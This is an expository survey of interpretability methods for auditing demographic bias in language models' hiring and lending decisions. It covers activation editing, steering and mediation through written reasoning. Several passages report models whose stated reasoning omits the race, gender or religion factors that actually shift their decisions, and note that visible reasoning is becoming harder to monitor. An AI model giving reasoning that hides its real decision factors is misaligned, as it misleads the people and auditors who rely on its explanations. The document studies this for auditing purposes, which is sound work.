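Researchers can often recover a person's group from a model's activations by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. This shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the output. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether such information affected the output of Mistral-7B, a language model asked to predict how 169 demographic groups would answer survey questions. In one attention head, groups with similar opinions tended to have similar activations. Yet copying this head's activations from one group to another never moved the predictions significantly towards the second group's real answers.

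Copying all 32 heads in that layer had a clear effect only for groups defined by race and political ideology, one of the six kinds tested. Even replacing the whole description of the group in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. A probe alone would have suggested a far stronger influence. But each intervention changed only a single layer. Robbani notes that other layers may have carried the same information, so the null results don't prove that the model ignores it.

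Researchers have also applied the method to wording as a proxy for gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares prompts in wording associated with women and with men, and copies activations between them one layer at a time. The largest changes in output came from layers 0 to 7. The measure records how far the output moves but not in which direction, so it can't show which group the wording helps.

### Neutralising race and gender

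*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) combined a name-substitution audit with a change to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates, using real IT résumés with names that signalled race (Black or White) and gender (female or male). Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With short prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

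The gaps in interview rates returned, reaching 12 percentage points, when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With a description of Meta, the race gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates and women. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason in writing first removed the race gap, but it came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

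Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four models whose parameters are public. The activations for one word in one layer form a long list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. The edit finds a direction along which the groups differ and moves every point to the same position along it:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios that signal one group or the other, and average each layer's activations for each group.
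2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the position of each group's average along u, and take the midpoint b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each list of activations v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along u. If Black names average 3 and White names average 1, the midpoint is 2, and the edit moves a word at 2.8 to 2. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender, at every word and in every layer.

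The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most half a point in two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models.

In another experiment, the résumés had no names but mentioned membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The same edit greatly reduced this gap, although the researchers had built the directions from scenarios that didn't involve these colleges.

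Access to activations can add most to an audit when several proxies influence a decision through the same direction. A name swap tests one proxy at a time, but a single edit to that direction can block the influence of names, colleges and hobbies together, along with proxies the tester never thought of. The college result supports this idea but doesn't establish that race is the whole explanation. As Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, a college also signals prestige and region, and Morehouse is a men's college, so it signals sex too.

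The remaining gaps are averages, so the edited models could still change individual decisions in opposite directions that cancel out. The edit also covers only the attributes the researchers chose. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) finds that language models favour women and Black candidates but penalise disabled candidates. Neutralising race and gender might not remove that penalty.

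### Differences that don't reach the output

A model can represent two groups differently and still make the same decisions about them. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for differences in how models represent people's competence. They averaged a layer's activations over statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average over statements by novices. They scored a person's expertise by the position of the model's activations along the resulting direction. Scores were generally higher when the person had a relevant profession, so the direction seems to capture something like competence.

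The researchers then added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" to professional questions. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Hispanic, Black and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender but did change with income. The evidence for the racial differences is uncertain, because the chart's caption reports no significant differences by gender or race, and it is unclear whether this includes the expertise scores.

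To test whether the direction affects hiring, Fuentes and Mueller added it to the activations or subtracted it, a technique called steering. These are the shares of candidates that each model chose to hire:

| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

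Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of outputs can miss biases inside a model. That is plausible, especially for a model like Llama-3-8B, which hires almost everyone, so its hiring rates can't differ much between groups. If hiring were more selective, a hidden difference might affect decisions. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found under selective hiring are consistent with this, but neither study tests the link.

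The steering results also don't show that the model ordinarily relies on this direction. Adding the direction raised Llama-3-8B's hiring rate, but without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Even if group affects the score and the score affects hiring, the pathway may not change any decisions, as in the earlier example of career gaps. A more direct test would give each woman the expertise score she would have had with a man's name, leave the other activations unchanged, and count how many decisions change.

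### How the choice of direction changes the result

A layer can contain thousands of activations, so researchers often summarise it by its position along one direction. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, show how much can depend on that choice. They asked models questions about photos, such as whether a photo showed a male nurse, then changed "male" to "female" and estimated how much of the change in the answer passed through each layer.

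For one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, they compared three ways of choosing the direction on a sample of 100:

| Direction | Share through layer 16 | Share through layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| The one along which activations vary most | 96.8% | 69.4% |
| The same, but computed from separate data | 94.3% | 58.4% |
| The difference between the two averages | 105.6% | 96.3% |

The last layer accounts for either a little over half of the effect or nearly all of it, depending on the direction. An auditor who reported only one figure would make the result seem more precise than it is.

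The shares of different layers also don't add up to 100%, because the same influence passes through one layer after another. A single share can exceed 100% if the rest of the effect has the opposite sign. In a larger version of the model, the effect through layer 31 was −0.165 and the total effect was −0.148, so that layer's share was 111%.

A layer's large share of the effect doesn't tell a developer where to intervene. When Zhao and colleagues weakened six layers one at a time, the effect measured through each layer correlated only weakly with the resulting change in bias (r = 0.33). Layer 16 had the second-largest effect of the six, but weakening it changed almost nothing. Six layers are too few for a precise correlation, and some of the apparent improvements may have come from damage to the model's vision. Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect passes through the layers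 when nobody replaces activations, and the result was close to zero. They therefore treat the shares as a measure of sensitivity to forced changes, not as an explanation of how the bias arises.

### Written reasoning as a mediator

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a name can influence the decision through this text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They chose eight résumés on which its answers varied from run to run, and generated 500 answers for each combination of résumé and name. They then grouped the sentences in the reasoning by meaning; one group, for example, contained remarks that a candidate was overqualified.

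On average, the sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. This figure comes from a regression that predicts each decision from the candidate's group and whether each of 16 kinds of sentence appeared. For example, if the gap were 10 points before the sentences were added to the regression and 2.25 points after, they would account for 77.5% of it. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

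The researchers didn't change any sentences to get this estimate, so it may partly reflect a common cause of the sentences and the decision. A name could push the model towards a yes before it writes anything, making both favourable sentences and a yes more likely. The regression would then overestimate the sentences' effect. In Macar and colleagues' example of this problem, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a no 99% of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier text has already settled the answer.

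They also measured each sentence's effect experimentally, by letting the model continue from points before and after it and comparing the answers. Sentences that made a yes more likely tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men, but the correlation was only 0.25. This is evidence that the reasoning transmits some of the difference, though it doesn't confirm a share as large as 77.5%.

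A stronger design is to copy reasoning from one prompt to another, as Macar and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a hint that favoured a wrong answer and selected reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then pasted the first part of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 answers. As they pasted in more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence.

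An auditor could do the same with résumés by taking the model's reasoning about a man's application, neutralising the name and pronouns, and pasting it into the prompt with the woman's version of the application. The change in decisions would estimate the effect that passes through the reasoning. The text should come from the model because, in other experiments by Macar and colleagues, handwritten sentences changed decisions much less than sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point.

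Searching a model's reasoning for prejudiced remarks is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions about social groups. Bias in the reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in the answers, with coefficients below 0.6 in most cases. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the commercial models' reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name.

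### Factors that the reasoning doesn't cite

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- Adding the factor to an application changes decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other, according to McNemar's test, the paired test that Gao and colleagues used for names.
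- Among the pairs of applications with different decisions, the reasoning cites the factor as a justification in at most 30%.

One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, the system creates two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it. The model under test judges both, and another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor. The researchers applied this to seven models and three tasks:

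| Task | Applications | Size of the effects found, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 2.6 to 6.0 |

Every effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. The search also found factors that earlier audits hadn't looked for, such as Spanish ability in hiring and English proficiency in lending. Either could be a proxy for ethnicity or national origin, although English proficiency may also be a qualification for some jobs.

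Strict statistical thresholds reduce the number of factors found, but the estimates that pass them tend to be too large. Arcuschin and colleagues instead describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, because their thresholds exclude borderline cases. The 95% interval includes zero for about a third of the effects they report. Their method still works fairly well. When they gave a model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants, the method detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time.

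The results exclude any factor that the model openly cites, however large its effect. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. A model may therefore have a short list of hidden factors because it often mentions race, rather than because race has no influence on it. The two versions of an application may also differ in more than the intended factor, and Arcuschin and colleagues note that tests of outputs alone can't isolate the exact causal pathway.

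Visible reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

### Limits of changing activations

A direction may capture more than the protected attribute. In the first hiring example, a direction built by comparing the women's files with the men's would mix sex with experience, so neutralising it would also remove some of the effect of experience. Karvonen and Marks reduced this risk by using scenarios designed to differ only in the demographic signal. But names can signal class as well as race, so a direction built from names may capture both.

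Other directions may still carry information about the attribute after an edit. Karvonen and Marks's formula can leave a difference between the groups because it divides by the standard deviations in step 2. Suppose a layer has two activations, the group averages differ by 2 in each, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The direction is then proportional to (2, 1). The edit subtracts 2.4 from the first difference and 1.2 from the second, which leaves −0.4 and 0.8. Later parts of the network could use these differences to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks repeat the edit in every layer, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

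An edit that makes race harder for a model to recognise could also weaken any safeguards that depend on recognising it. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after it was trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. This training reduced negative associations with Black people in explicit questions but increased them in indirect tests. The study attributes the increase to weaker recognition of race, because the trained model tended to treat "black" as a colour in ambiguous prompts.

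Edits can also push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. When Karvonen and Marks set the demographic directions to zero instead of the midpoint, Gemma-3 could no longer give valid answers. A subtler disturbance could change decisions without visible malfunction, and a tester might mistake the change for an effect of race. To check for this, the tester could make an edit of the same size along an unrelated direction and see whether decisions change as much. Karvonen and Marks also found that their edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias.

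Many employers use commercial models whose activations outsiders can't access. Karvonen and Marks could audit the outputs of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could not edit the models. An outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation, or would have to assume that an open model works the same way.

Full access to a model would not guarantee a full explanation of it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. An auditor also can't check every possible input instead, because that has so far worked only for small networks.

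An activation that represents education is also a different mediator from education itself. Changing the activation can show how the model uses the information it receives about education, but not how sex or race affected the applicant's schooling, an effect that belongs to the social graph.
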